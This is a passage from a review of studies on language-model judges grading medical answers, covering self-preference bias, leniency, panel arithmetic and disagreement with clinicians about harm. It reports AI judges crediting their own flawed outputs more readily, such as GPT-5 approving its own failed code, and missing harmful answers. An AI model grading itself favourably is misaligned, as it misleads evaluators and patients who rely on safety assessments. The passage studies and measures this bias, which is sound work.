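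The judges gave four scores from 1 to 5. Three covered the final diagnosis, the differential diagnosis (the conditions considered when the patient arrived) and the reasoning. The fourth, patient safety, reflected the risk to a patient whose doctors followed the tested diagnosis instead of the specialists'. A regression estimated how much higher a judge scored diagnoses from its own provider, after accounting for the case and each judge's leniency.

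| Score | Same-provider effect | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis | +0.041 | −0.000 to +0.082 |
| Differential diagnosis | +0.003 | −0.035 to +0.040 |
| Reasoning | +0.024 | −0.021 to +0.068 |
| Patient safety | +0.037 | −0.008 to +0.081 |

Differences in quality between the three providers largely cancel in this design. For example, o3 gives each diagnosis from an OpenAI model a same-provider grade, and the other two judges each give it an other-provider grade. The diagnosis's quality therefore affects both sides of the comparison.

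Rouillard and colleagues conclude that the judges show no self-preference. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, that any average same-provider effect is probably below 0.08 points. All four estimates are positive, and the interval for the final diagnosis only just includes zero. The paper also says that the result holds for every judge, but its table averages the three judges into one estimate per score.

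Other medical studies also gave their judges the correct answer, but their results were less reassuring. *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) introduced MedQADE, a set of 3,800 fill-in-the-gap questions from flashcards that German medical students use. Five models filled the gaps, usually with a single term. Nine judges, including those five, then marked each answer correct or incorrect, and ten physicians supplied the reference grades.

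Four of the five models marked their own answers correct more often than judges from other model families did, by 7.9 to 16.3 percentage points. The exception, Qwen3-4B, marked its own answers correct 4.4 points less often than those judges did. Judges also favored answers from another model in their own family in five of six pairings, by 4.0 to 11.5 points. In the sixth, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite marked Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correct 6.2 points less often than judges from other families did.

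These differences are much larger than those in the South African study, but they reflect general leniency as well as self-preference. Philipp and colleagues compared different judges on the same answers without subtracting how lenient each judge was overall. The judges were also small or inexpensive models that ran with little or no reasoning. Gemma 3 4B answered only 17.8% of the questions correctly, and its grades agreed poorly with the physicians' (kappa 0.33). A judge that weak may approve its own wrong answer because it can't identify the right one.

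A judge could have looked at the flashcard's answer, which was in the prompt, but the judges were instructed to use it for orientation and not as a grading key. The South African judges, by contrast, had to score how well each diagnosis matched the specialists' conclusions.

Even a judge with an answer key may fail to use it. In *CLEXEVAL*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) gave 40 rare cases to GPT-4o-mini and HuatuoGPT-o1, a small model trained for medicine, and removed the most telling clues step by step. Two physicians and two senior medical interns scored the outputs and gave 142 of them 0.25 or less out of 1. Four judges then graded these failures after being given the correct diagnosis. GPT-4o-mini passed 47.9% of the failures, and HuatuoGPT-o1 passed all 138 for which it returned a valid score.

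Ajmal M. and colleagues also report a self-preference of +0.096 for HuatuoGPT-o1, but this matters much less than the 100% pass rate, which shows extreme leniency toward both models. An evaluator who noticed only the self-preference might let HuatuoGPT-o1 judge other companies' models, and it would presumably be just as lenient with them.

### Separating favoritism from leniency

Afrasyab tested how models respond when a patient's message is incomplete. He took the first 50 conversations from a subset of HealthBench and deleted the second half of the user's last message. Four models each replied to all 50 conversations, and each model then graded all 200 replies. A reply passed if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed uncertainty or asked a question. It failed if it gave a confident answer as though nothing were missing, which the study calls unsafe over-commitment.

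The table shows the percentage of replies that failed. Bold marks the grades that models gave themselves.

| Replies by | Judge: Opus 4.8 | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Grok 4.3 | Judge: Gemini 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | **6** | 6 | 10 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 | **14** | 33 | 36 |
| Grok 4.3 | 22 | 16 | **26** | 26 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 28 | 28 | 44 | **28** |

GPT-5.5 failed 14% of its own replies, while the other three judges failed 30% of them on average. As the only judge, GPT-5.5 ranked itself second of four. When each model's grades of its own replies were excluded, GPT-5.5 came third, close to last place. The full panel's ranking stayed the same whichever single judge Afrasyab removed, so the problem arose only when GPT-5.5 judged alone.

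Both the change in rank and the change from 14% to 30% need careful reading. When GPT-5.5 was the judge, it ranked ahead of Grok by only one reply, with seven failures to Grok's eight. Part of the 16-point difference is due to leniency. The difference-in-differences is about 11 points for GPT-5.5, 11 for Gemini, 4 for Grok and −2 for Opus, though the previous section showed that this measure is slightly too high in a small panel. The four models' raw gaps average 4.5 points, and leniency cancels out in that average.

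The regression also suggests that judges favor their own provider's answers. The same-provider coefficient shared across judges is +0.35, with a confidence interval of +0.16 to +0.56. For GPT-5.5 alone, the estimate is +0.52, but the confidence interval of −0.10 to +1.35 includes zero. The study therefore gives better evidence of an average effect across the panel than of a bias in GPT-5.5 specifically, even though GPT-5.5 is the most striking example.

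With 50 conversations, a few verdicts can change the result. Opus failed only four more of GPT-5.5's replies than GPT-5.5 itself did, and Gemini failed eleven more. The conversations were the first 50 in the file, not a random sample. The deletions also didn't always work as intended. When Afrasyab checked 33 of the shortened prompts, 14 were still answerable and 7 were administrative or rewriting tasks. In one conversation, the deletion removed the user's question and left a message ending in "I'd like", but Grok still interpreted the user's cholesterol results. Judges disagreed more often on prompts that were still answerable, so some of their disagreement may come from unclear test cases.

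The analysis was also post hoc. The original plan had GPT-5.5 as the only judge, and the four-judge panel and the same-provider regression came later, in response to review. A researcher who has already seen some results can choose, even unintentionally, the analysis that makes an effect look clearest, and a p-value doesn't account for this. Adding judges from other providers is an obvious check, so there is no particular reason to distrust the analysis, but confirming the result would take a larger study that plans the comparison in advance.

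A study of a different task shows how much adjusting for leniency can change the results. Søfteland, Kvernebo and Bhatti-Søfteland (2026), in *Identity-cued scoring asymmetry in LLM verification of realist CMO extraction*, used models to help with a realist review, which asks why an intervention works in some settings and not in others. Five models extracted explanations from published material, and one judge from each model family scored all the extractions from 0 to 3, with cues about which model had written them. The paper is a preprint that has not passed peer review.

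Before adjustment, four of the five judges favored answers from their own model family, the same count as in MedQADE. But the judges differed in strictness by 0.43 points. After Søfteland and colleagues adjusted for this, the remaining preference of the Gemini, Grok and Qwen judges was smaller than the variation in a judge's scores when it regraded the same material. The results for Claude and Codex were borderline.

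A consistent preference smaller than this variation can still matter, because it does not average out over many answers as random variation does. The finding is most useful as a warning about unadjusted results such as MedQADE's, where nobody yet knows how much of the apparent favoritism would remain after the same correction.

### The results on one scale

The biases of 1.22 and 0.041 can't be compared directly, because the first is measured in positions and the second in points. Ansari and colleagues also collected scores, which allow a fairer comparison. The biases in those scores, some positive and some negative, average +0.17 points on the scale from 0 to 5. For the consultations, the same calculation gives +0.11 to +0.17, depending on the number of turns.

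| Study | Whose answers the judge favors | Average effect | Share of the full scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari and colleagues, questions | Its own | +0.17 points | 3.4% |
| Ansari and colleagues, consultations | Its own | +0.11 to +0.17 points | 2.2% to 3.4% |
| Rouillard and colleagues | Its provider's | +0.003 to +0.041 points | 0.1% to 1.0% |
| Afrasyab | Its own | +4.5 percentage points | 4.5% |

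A yes-or-no verdict isn't fully comparable with a score, so the last column gives only a rough idea of size. MedQADE is missing because four of its nine judges didn't write any of the answers, so leniency doesn't cancel out when its results are averaged.

On this scale, the Stanford effect is three to four times the largest South African one. The difference is still real, since even the upper end of the South African confidence intervals is only 2% of the scale. But in both studies, the average effect on scores is small compared with the gap between a good answer and a bad one.

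A small change in score can still move a model several places in a ranking. In the Stanford study, the models in second to sixth place had average scores within 0.25 points of one another. Adding 0.17 points to Gemini 3.1 Pro's average would have lifted it from sixth place to third. The same bias can therefore seriously distort a ranking of similar models while having little effect on estimates of how good their answers are.

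### What could explain the remaining difference

No study changed one feature of the design while keeping the others fixed, so the following explanations are inferences.

The answer key is the most plausible reason that Rouillard and colleagues found smaller effects than Ansari and colleagues or Afrasyab, neither of whom supplied a reference answer. A judge given the specialists' diagnosis doesn't need to rely on its own medical judgment, which its own answers probably reflect. Its preferences also have less influence, because matching two diagnoses is a narrower task than deciding which of eight answers is most useful.

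MedQADE and CLExEval seem to contradict this, since their judges also saw the correct answer. But the MedQADE instructions discouraged judges from grading by it, and the CLExEval judges were small models that often ignored it. Together, the studies suggest that a reference answer helps only if the judge uses it. To test this directly, the eight Stanford judges could grade the same answers twice, once with a physician's answer and once without.

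Averaging over judges could also hide a bias. A single coefficient for three judges would be about 0.04 whether each favored its own provider by 0.04 points or one did by 0.12 points and the other two not at all. The second possibility is worth checking because rank bias in the Stanford results was nine times as large for one judge as for another. But averaging alone can't explain the whole gap, since the +0.17 from Stanford is also an average.

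The South African study also measured bias toward a provider, while the other two mostly measured bias toward a judge's own answers. Judges were scoring their own answers in only about a third of its same-provider grades. In the rest, they scored another model from the same provider, as when o3 scored GPT-5.1. If judges favored only their own answers, the study's coefficient of 0.041 would be about a third of the true effect, which would be roughly 0.12 points. That would remove most of the disagreement. However, the Stanford rankings are evidence against this explanation. If a provider's second model shares most of the preference of the model that wrote the answer, as the calculation above suggests, mixing the two kinds of grades would shrink the effect by only about a tenth.

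The South African team also used older judges, from 2025, while the Stanford team used GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other models from 2026. Newer judges might favor their own answers more, perhaps because their criteria for a good answer are more distinctive, but there is little evidence for this. MedQADE found positive differences with several judges from 2025, although it didn't adjust those differences for leniency, and nobody has compared old and new judges on the same medical test.

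The form of the answers may also matter, because a set of diagnoses with standard disease codes reveals less of a model's style than a full answer to a clinician does. MedQADE's answers are single medical terms, which have almost no style. If its judges really did favor their own terms, shared beliefs about the right answer are a more likely reason than a preference for familiar writing.

### Harm or general quality

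Of these results, only the patient safety score in the South African study concerns harm to patients. The same-provider effect on that score was +0.037 points, with an interval that included zero. The score covers the risk of following a wrong diagnosis, not the harm in an answer to a patient's question.

Afrasyab graded a behavior related to safety. A confident answer to an incomplete question can be dangerous or harmless, and the pass-or-fail criterion didn't distinguish the two. A reply that gave sensible conditional advice and told the user when to seek urgent care could fail.

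The Stanford judges graded general quality. Their five criteria included accuracy and completeness, which relate to commission harm and omission harm respectively, but two others concerned sources and how easily a reader could verify the answer. A judge could prefer its own answer for its sources and still notice every dangerous statement in it. MedQADE graded correctness. Judges were instructed to mark potentially dangerous statements as incorrect, but harmless mistakes received the same mark. CLExEval graded diagnostic reasoning, and the realist review graded the extraction of evidence.

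An average score can also hide a judge's failure to detect severely harmful answers. Suppose 2% of a model's answers deserve the lowest safety score, 1, and its own provider's judge gives all of them a 5. If the judge is otherwise fair, its average is too high by 0.02 × 4 = 0.08 points. That difference is within the confidence interval of the South African safety score, even though the judge would miss every severely harmful answer from its own provider.

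Comparing a judge's sensitivity on its own provider's answers with its sensitivity on other providers' answers would show whether it favors its own, but this requires answers that physicians have already identified as harmful. CLExEval comes closest, because clinicians had already marked all 142 of its outputs as failures. But as a judge, HuatuoGPT-o1 missed every failure it validly scored, regardless of which model wrote the answer, so there was no difference in sensitivity to measure.

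## Why judges favor their own outputs, and what reduces it without physicians

Researchers have proposed four main reasons why a judge might favor its own answers. Each leads to a prediction that an experiment can check.

| Proposed cause | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The judge recognizes its own text | The bias grows when the judge knows who wrote each answer |
| Its own text is familiar to it | The bias disappears among equally familiar answers |
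| Its answers really are better | The judge favors its own answers only when they are better |
| It shares a style, a preference for length or training data with the author | The bias extends to similar answers, especially from related models |

### Recognizing its own text

In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models better at recognizing their own news summaries also favored them more. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, by Chen and colleagues, describes the relationship as linear. Recognition could cause the preference, but both could also increase as models become more capable.

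When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the summary experiments with their control for uncertainty, the favoritism disappeared. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave their own inferior summaries roughly a 50% chance of winning and other models' inferior summaries a chance 18 to 23 percentage points higher.

Pombal, Rei and Martins tested recognition more directly in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They asked nine open-weight judges whether each output was their own, then compared how readily the judges gave undeserved credit to their own outputs and to those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. On the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that judges recognized as their own and 0.72 for those they didn't. On the medical benchmark HealthBench, the ratios were 1.01 and 0.78. Judges graded their own outputs more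 leniently when they recognized them, but on HealthBench this only brought them up to equal treatment. A judge might also identify an output as its own because the output fits its standards, which would reverse cause and effect.

Ansari and colleagues had their eight judges rank the answers to 200 questions twice, once without names and once with every answer labeled with its author. Rank bias fell slightly with the labels, from +1.24 to +1.15 positions, a change of −0.094 positions (95% confidence interval −0.148 to −0.040), or about 8% of the bias. If knowing the author caused the bias, the labels should have increased it. Bias fell for seven of the eight judges, though only Claude Opus 5's drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

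*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a way to correct biased judges, cites a similar result from Koo and colleagues, in which large models favored themselves less when real names were visible and small models favored themselves more. Large models may compensate for self-preference when their own name is shown. Hiding names is a weak safeguard, because the judges in the main Stanford experiment favored their own answers even though no names were shown.

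### Familiar text

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) given the text before it. Perplexity summarizes how surprising a whole text is to the model:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln P(token | earlier tokens))

Perplexity is 4 if a model gives every token a probability of 1/4 and 2 if it gives every token a probability of 1/2, so lower values mean more predictable text. A model usually writes text to which it assigns high probability, so its own answers tend to have low perplexity.

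According to Ansari and colleagues, *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, by Wataoka and colleagues, found that judges rated low-perplexity responses more highly than human evaluators did. This would explain self-preference without the judge recognizing its own text. A judge would rate any familiar text more highly, and its own would be the most familiar.

If so, a judge should treat its own answers and other models' answers alike when their perplexity is similar. Pombal and colleagues sorted all outputs into four groups by perplexity and recalculated the ratio within each. In the group with the lowest perplexity, the ratio was still 1.48 on LiveCodeBench and 1.03 on HealthBench. The other groups contained too few of the judges' own outputs to be informative.

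The LiveCodeBench result is evidence that familiarity isn't the whole explanation. The HealthBench result is weaker evidence, because the nine judges in this test had an average ratio of about 1 to begin with, so there was little bias to explain. GPT-5, which had the highest ratio on HealthBench, wasn't in the test because its perplexity isn't available to outside researchers. The groups are also wide, so a judge's own outputs could still be more familiar than the others in the same group.

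### Better answers

Chen and colleagues used math, multiple-choice and programming questions to test whether judges prefer their own answers because those answers are right. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven other models, seeing each pair in both orders.

Models that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations from 0.71 to 0.90, and they preferred their own answers more often. Most of that preference was justified. On math problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, Qwen2.5 72B was right 97% of the time when it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong, it still chose that answer 86% of the time.

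The two figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a judge compares its own answer with another on 100 questions, and exactly one of the two is correct each time. It picks its own answer all 95 times that answer is correct, and four of the five times it is wrong. Then 95 of its 99 votes for itself (96%) are justified, even though it chose 80% of its own wrong answers. The five questions it got wrong matter most in a study of medical harm.

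Not all of the 86% is favoritism. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control for uncertainty to the same set of math problems, an excess of 20 percentage points remained for Qwen2.5 72B, based on only 20 questions.

A strong model's errors may also be harder to spot than a weak model's. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly approved its own code on 128 of the 337 tests it had failed, or 38%, which is 20 times the average of 1.9% for unrelated models' code. To check whether difficulty explained the gap, Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how accurately all 12 judges had graded it. The ratio fell but stayed between 7 and 15 in most groups. This grouping controls for difficulty that all judges share, but not for misunderstandings particular to GPT-5.

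Answer quality doesn't explain the medical results either. On HealthBench criteria that both GPT-5 and a comparison model had failed, GPT-5 credited itself more readily than it credited the other model, by a ratio of 1.30 to 1.46. In the Stanford study, even the two lowest-ranked models favored their own answers. In both studies, though, other language models judged the answers' quality.

### Length, style and shared training

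Judges generally prefer longer answers. Ansari and colleagues found that doubling an answer's length was associated with ranking 1.31 places higher on single questions and 1.66 to 3.00 places higher in consultations. They also cite a 2026 preprint by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which long clinical responses kept high scores even when paired with unrelated questions.

Length affects all judges' grades, but a preference that all judges share can't produce rank bias, because the author and the outside judges rank the same answer. Length would cause self-preference only if it affected the author more than the others, and the evidence for this is mixed. Doubling the length was associated with 0.54 positions less rank bias on single questions but 0.24 to 0.33 positions more in consultations. The decrease on single questions may be partly a ceiling effect, since an answer that outside judges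 already rank near the top has less room to rise. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that the ratio rose from 0.96 for judges' shortest answers to 1.10 for their longest. They suggest that long outputs are harder to evaluate.

Shared training explains the HealthBench results better. If a judge favors its own answers because it learned certain ideas about what a good answer contains, it should also favor models that learned the same ideas. For ten of the twelve judges, the ratio for related models was within 0.06 of the ratio for the judge's own answers. GPT-5 had the largest difference, with 1.54 for itself and 1.37 for its relative GPT-OSS-120B. Llama 4 Maverick disfavored its own answers (0.71) and its relative's (0.72) about equally. These results agree with the previous section's rough estimate that a provider's second model shares most of the authoring model's preference for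 its own answers.

Self-preference may also extend to models from other providers. Pombal and colleagues cite work by Li and colleagues showing that judges can favor models trained on text that the judges generated. An evaluator who picks a judge from another provider can't always rule this out, because developers don't fully disclose their training data.

Of the four causes, shared training fits the medical evidence best. Recognition doesn't explain why naming the authors weakened the bias, and familiarity hasn't been tested on the judges with the strongest medical self-preference. But no study has tested whether otherwise identical models trained on different data have different preferences, so this explanation remains an inference.

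### Changing the rubric

Ansari and colleagues found practically the same self-preference without rubric criteria (see the previous section). Removing the criteria should have reduced the bias if they rewarded a style that some judges share. The rankings also changed little, and judges preferred the same answer in a pair with and without the criteria 91.5% of the time.

The opposite approach is to use criteria so precise that judgments do not depend on taste. Pombal and colleagues tested this with IFEval, whose instructions a program can verify, such as "no commas", and with LiveCodeBench, where a test either passes or fails. On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve judges significantly favored their own code. On IFEval, eleven had ratios above 1, but only two of the ratios were statistically significant. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 on IFEval depends on only seven wrongly approved failures out of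 32.

Separate yes-or-no criteria produced less self-preference than direct comparisons between two answers, but they were not clearly better than giving each answer an overall score. An evaluator who currently uses comparisons can therefore reduce the bias by switching, but not eliminate it.

Because of the remaining bias, GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 points too many on a 100-point scale when judging medical answers on HealthBench, and Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 too many. Pombal and colleagues calculated these figures by taking the difference between each judge's score for a model and a reference score, then subtracting that judge's average difference across all 12 models. The figures are slightly low because the average includes the judge's own answers. GPT-5 favored itself over the other 11 models by 4.6 × 12/11, or about 5 points.

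These are the two largest values among the 12 judges. Five judges gave themselves fewer extra points than they usually give. Four judges from the Llama and Qwen families also gave 3 to 5 extra points to Gemma 3 4B, so its 10.9 may partly reflect errors that weaker judges share. GPT-5's extra points didn't change its rank, because the reference already put it eight points ahead of the next model, but the same number of extra points could decide the winner between two closely matched models.

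A majority vote of five language models set the reference. One of them, GPT-OSS-120B, is related to GPT-5, which could hide some of the bias. When the researchers left GPT-5's family out of the vote, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

Judges were more likely to overlook a reference-confirmed penalty in their own answers than in others', but the effect was small, an 8% increase in the odds beyond what they showed on positive criteria. For criteria in conversations about emergency referrals, the odds roughly doubled, although the data fit anything from a 1.2-fold to a 3.9-fold increase. An answer that fails to send someone to an emergency department can cause serious harm, so this result is worth testing against physicians' grades.

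### Asking the judge to reason first

Findings are mixed on whether reasoning reduces self-preference. Chen and colleagues found that judges chose their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned step by step before the verdict, and that models trained to produce long chains of reasoning chose them least often. Roytburg and colleagues found inconsistent effects once they controlled for uncertainty, and some Qwen models favored themselves more after reasoning.

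In Pombal and colleagues' IFEval test, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy rose from 84% to 92% with reasoning, but its self-preference ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. GPT-5's ratio did not clearly change.

These results can all be true because the studies measure different things. Suppose a judge misses 40% of the errors in its own outputs and 40% of those in other models' outputs. If reasoning reduces these rates to 15% and 10%, the judge misses far fewer errors, but the ratio between the two rates rises from 1 to 1.5. This clearly improves estimates of how often models cause harm, though it could worsen comparisons between the judge's own model and its competitors.

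*Breaking the Mirror* (2025) describes another approach, steering, which adds a vector to the judge's activations to suppress unjustified self-preference. The vectors were unreliable when the judge was right to prefer its own answer. This is a serious limitation because an evaluator doesn't know in advance which preferences are justified. Steering also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial judges.

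### The arithmetic of a mixed panel

Averaging scores across a panel reduces the effect of each judge's bias. If one of J judges adds a bias b to its own model's score and the others are fair, that model's average score is too high by b/J. With b = 0.5 points and five judges, the error is 0.1 points.

When every judge also has a model in the test, each model gets its own bonus. The gap between models i and j is then wrong by:

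(b(i) − b(j)) / J

If two models each have a judge on the panel and the judges favor their own models equally, the biases cancel out when those two models are compared. A model with no judge on the panel gets no such bonus, which puts it at a disadvantage against both.

GPT-5.6 Sol's rank bias of 2.94 likewise improved its average rank in the panel of eight by 2.94/8 = 0.37 positions. In the full panel, Sol's average position was 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. When each model's ranking of itself was excluded, Sol fell behind Sonnet, at 4.7 to Sonnet's 4.5.

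Averaging across a panel dilutes self-preference less when two judges come from the same provider. By the previous section's rough estimates, a model favors its own output by 1.39 positions, and the provider's other model favors that output by 1.16. In a panel of eight, the two together shift the average by (1.39 + 1.16)/8 = 0.32 positions, compared with 0.17 for the author alone. Eight judges from eight providers therefore protect better against this bias than eight judges from four providers.

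Removing a model's own judge eliminates b completely, but it creates a different problem. Each model now has a different set of judges, and some sets are more severe than others. If l is a judge's leniency, the gap between models i and j is wrong by:

(l(j) − l(i)) / (J − 1)

In the three-judge example from earlier, judge A adds a point to every grade and judge C subtracts one. Answers A and C deserve 8 and 4, but they average 7.5 and 4.5 when each model's own judge is excluded. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 3 because the exclusion removes the lenient judge from answer A's average and the severe judge from answer C's. If answer C had deserved 7.5, it would have beaten answer A by 8 to 7.5 despite being worse.

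Evaluators can correct for each judge's leniency by estimating it from the judge's grades of other models' answers, as in the fit described earlier. A simpler solution is to use the same judges for every model and choose them from providers with no model in the test. Each judge's leniency then affects all models equally. Neither method removes a preference that comes from shared training data.

The b/J rule applies to averages. When judges give yes-or-no verdicts and the majority decides, a judge affects the result only if the others are evenly split. Suppose three judges each catch 80% of harmful answers, and their errors are independent. The majority catches 89.6%. If one judge catches only 60% of its own model's harmful answers, the majority still catches 83.2% of them. The other two judges disagree on 32% of these answers, and the biased judge misses an extra 20% of that group, which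 lowers the majority's rate by 6.4 percentage points.

Real judges' errors are not independent. Pombal and colleagues report that on LiveCodeBench, a majority vote of five judges reduced the ratio for GPT-5's code from 20 to 4.2, so the panel still wrongly approved that code far more readily than other models' code. On IFEval, none of the reductions was statistically significant on its own.

The paper credits the improvement mainly to accurate judges and, to a lesser extent, to having several model families. Its regression doesn't establish this, because it predicts the average of the judges' individual ratios instead of the ratio for their joint vote. Panels with more accurate judges had higher averages. Accurate judges may still make better panels.

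### Why consensus is not correctness

Zhang and colleagues go further than averaging and adjust each judge toward the rest of the panel. Their method, UDA, starts from Elo ratings, which chess organizations use to rank players. After each comparison, a model's rating changes by:

K × (actual result − expected result)

The expected result depends on the two models' current ratings, and K determines how much one comparison counts. Ordinary Elo uses the same K every time, but UDA uses a small neural network to choose K for each comparison and to soften the verdict. The network's inputs measure how similar the two answers are to each other and to the judge's own answer to the same question, so it can give less weight to a verdict that the judge's preference for its own style may have influenced.

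The network learns, without any human grades, to bring each judge's ratings closer to the average of all ten judges' ordinary ratings. On 100 new general-purpose questions, this reduced disagreement between judges by 63%. The average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.65 to 0.81.

The simple average of the ten judges' ratings did even better, with a correlation of 0.89. UDA is therefore mainly useful for someone who wants to improve a single judge. An evaluator who already has ratings from all ten can average them instead, at least on questions like these.

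Training for agreement can make judges less accurate, as one of the paper's experiments shows. When the researchers withheld the judge's own answer from the network, disagreement fell by 66%, slightly more than when the answer was included, but the correlation with human ratings dropped to 0.51, lower than with no correction. The paper calls this a "false consensus". The experiment also supports the idea that judges favor answers like their own, because the correction worked only when the network could measure that similarity.

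It helps to split a judge's grade into parts:

grade from judge k = correct grade + m + e(k)

Here m is an error that all the judges share, and e(k) is judge k's own error. Averaging over many judges shrinks the e(k) terms but leaves m unchanged. Disagreement between judges depends only on the e(k) terms, so it gives no information about the size of m.

Suppose an answer about crushing chest pain never mentions an ambulance, and physicians would rate its harm at 4 out of 5. Five judges give it 1, 1, 2, 2 and 4, for an average of 2. Replacing each score with that average removes all disagreement, but the average error stays at 2 points, and the one judge that matched the physicians now has the wrong score too.

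Pombal and colleagues found evidence that judges share errors. They selected the IFEval and LiveCodeBench criteria that every model had failed, so the correct verdict was always "not met". The judges tended to approve the same failures, agreeing more often than they would have by chance if their mistakes were unrelated. Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 means chance agreement, was 0.31 on IFEval and 0.15 on LiveCodeBench. The failures were missed instructions and faulty code, so these figures don't measure how often medical judges overlook the same harm, which would require grades from outside the panel.

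## Where judges and physicians disagree about harm

A judge can treat every provider fairly and still misjudge harm. Several studies from 2026 compared judges with clinicians who graded the same material. Across these studies, judges erred in both directions. Some approved answers that clinicians considered unsafe, while another flagged danger in twice as many decisions as clinicians did.

### Judges that approve too much

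Afrasyab had four judges grade replies to incomplete patient messages and had two independent clinicians grade 50 of the same replies. The clinicians used the judges' criterion for handling missing information and did not see the models' names or the judges' verdicts.

| Grader | Replies approved |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
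| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Stricter clinician | 52% |

All four judges approved significantly more replies than the stricter clinician did. Only GPT-5.5 clearly approved more than the more lenient one, and Grok approved slightly fewer. Whether Grok counts as lenient or severe therefore depends on which clinician is right.

The two clinicians gave the same verdict on 37 of the 50 replies, for a kappa of 0.47. Afrasyab suggests that they may have followed different but defensible policies. One clinician may expect a model to ask for the missing facts before it gives any advice, while the other accepts conditional safety advice from a model that admits its uncertainty. If so, more grading won't settle the difference, because the rubric has to specify which policy to apply.

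The criterion leaves considerable room for interpretation. In one test case, a user's message broke off at "Is doing only 1 line of coke s". Gemini identified the message as incomplete, guessed the rest and answered with a firm no. GPT-5.5, as the judge, failed this reply for being too confident, but a clinician might reasonably accept it.

The judges were most lenient, compared with the human graders, in the 28 of 50 cases where the message asked for a clinical decision and the deletion had removed relevant information. The judges approved 79% of these replies on average, while a majority of the human graders approved 50%. In the eight cases that involved only administrative or rewriting tasks, the gap was 3 percentage points. These numbers are less independent than the ones in the table because Afrasyab, who sorted the cases, was also the third human grader.

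### Combining the judges' verdicts

A panel's verdict depends on how many judges have to approve a reply. Afrasyab compared several approval rules with each clinician's grades. The stricter clinician failed 24 of the 50 replies and the more lenient one failed 15. For each clinician, the table shows how many of the failed replies each rule also failed ("caught") and how many of the approved replies it failed ("wrongly failed").

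| A reply passes if it is approved by | Stricter clinician: caught, of 24 | Stricter clinician: wrongly failed, of 26 | Lenient clinician: caught, of 15 | Lenient clinician: wrongly failed, of 35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 alone | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 8 | 2 | 7 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash alone | 12 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| Grok 4.3 alone | 15 | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| At least two of the four judges | 8 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
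| At least three of the four judges | 12 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| All four judges | 16 | 3 | 10 | 9 |
| Most judges from other providers | 12 | 3 | 8 | 7 |

When all four judges must approve a reply, any one of them can fail it. This rule had the highest agreement with the stricter clinician (kappa 0.56, compared with 0.26 for GPT-5.5 alone). Almost all of the benefit came from Grok, a strict judge that caught 15 of the 24 replies on its own. The other three judges together caught one more and wrongly failed one more. Measured against the lenient clinician, they caught no additional replies and wrongly failed two more.

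Excluding the judge from the reply's own provider still missed half of the replies that the stricter clinician failed, so self-preference can't be the main cause of the judges' leniency. The exclusion did catch more of them than requiring two of four approvals. However, its counts are identical to those for requiring three of four, so the improvement may come from the higher threshold instead of the exclusion.

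With only 50 replies, these results don't establish which rule is best. The 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.56 runs from 0.27 to 0.79, and Afrasyab describes the comparison as exploratory.

The four judges were more reliable when they unanimously rejected a reply than when they unanimously approved one. They all rejected the same six replies, and so did both clinicians. They all approved another 31, but the lenient clinician approved only 84% of those and the stricter clinician 74%. The stricter clinician considered about a quarter of the 31 overconfident.

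### A judge that sees too much harm

The opposite error appears in a study of hospital decisions. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined how often AI systems reach a correct diagnosis through decisions that could hurt the patient. They replayed 300 patient cases in stages, releasing test results in the order clinicians could have known them. At each stage, an AI system chose tests and treatment and decided whether to discharge the patient.

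The judge was Qwen3.8-27B, which wasn't one of the tested systems and so never graded its own decisions. It rated each decision's potential harm as 0 (none), 1 (mild), 2 (moderate) or 3 (severe), and decisions rated 2 or higher counted as "potentially unsafe". People with clinical backgrounds then rated 1,372 of the decisions, with three raters for each. The median of the three ratings became the reference unless they differed widely, in which case a senior physician set it.

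With the sample weighted to represent all the decisions, the judge rated 50.0% of them potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% in the clinicians' reference. Of the decisions that the judge rated severe, 71% had a lower rating in the reference. Kappa was 0.21 for potential harm, 0.28 for whether a decision was clinically unacceptable and 0.54 for whether the final diagnosis was acceptable.

A judge that flags twice as many decisions as clinicians do might seem safe, if wasteful. The published figures make it possible to check. Chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.235 + 0.5 × 0.765 = 0.50, so a kappa of 0.21 implies a raw agreement of 0.50 + 0.21 × 0.50 = 0.605. Only one table fits these numbers, shown here per 100 decisions:

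| | Clinicians: potentially unsafe | Clinicians: not potentially unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge flags | 17 | 33 | 50 |
| Judge does not flag | 6.5 | 43.5 | 50 |
| Total | 23.5 | 76.5 | 100 |

The judge was severe on average, but it didn't detect harm reliably. Its sensitivity was about 72%, so it missed more than a quarter of the decisions that clinicians considered potentially unsafe. Its specificity was about 57%, and two thirds of its flags were false alarms.

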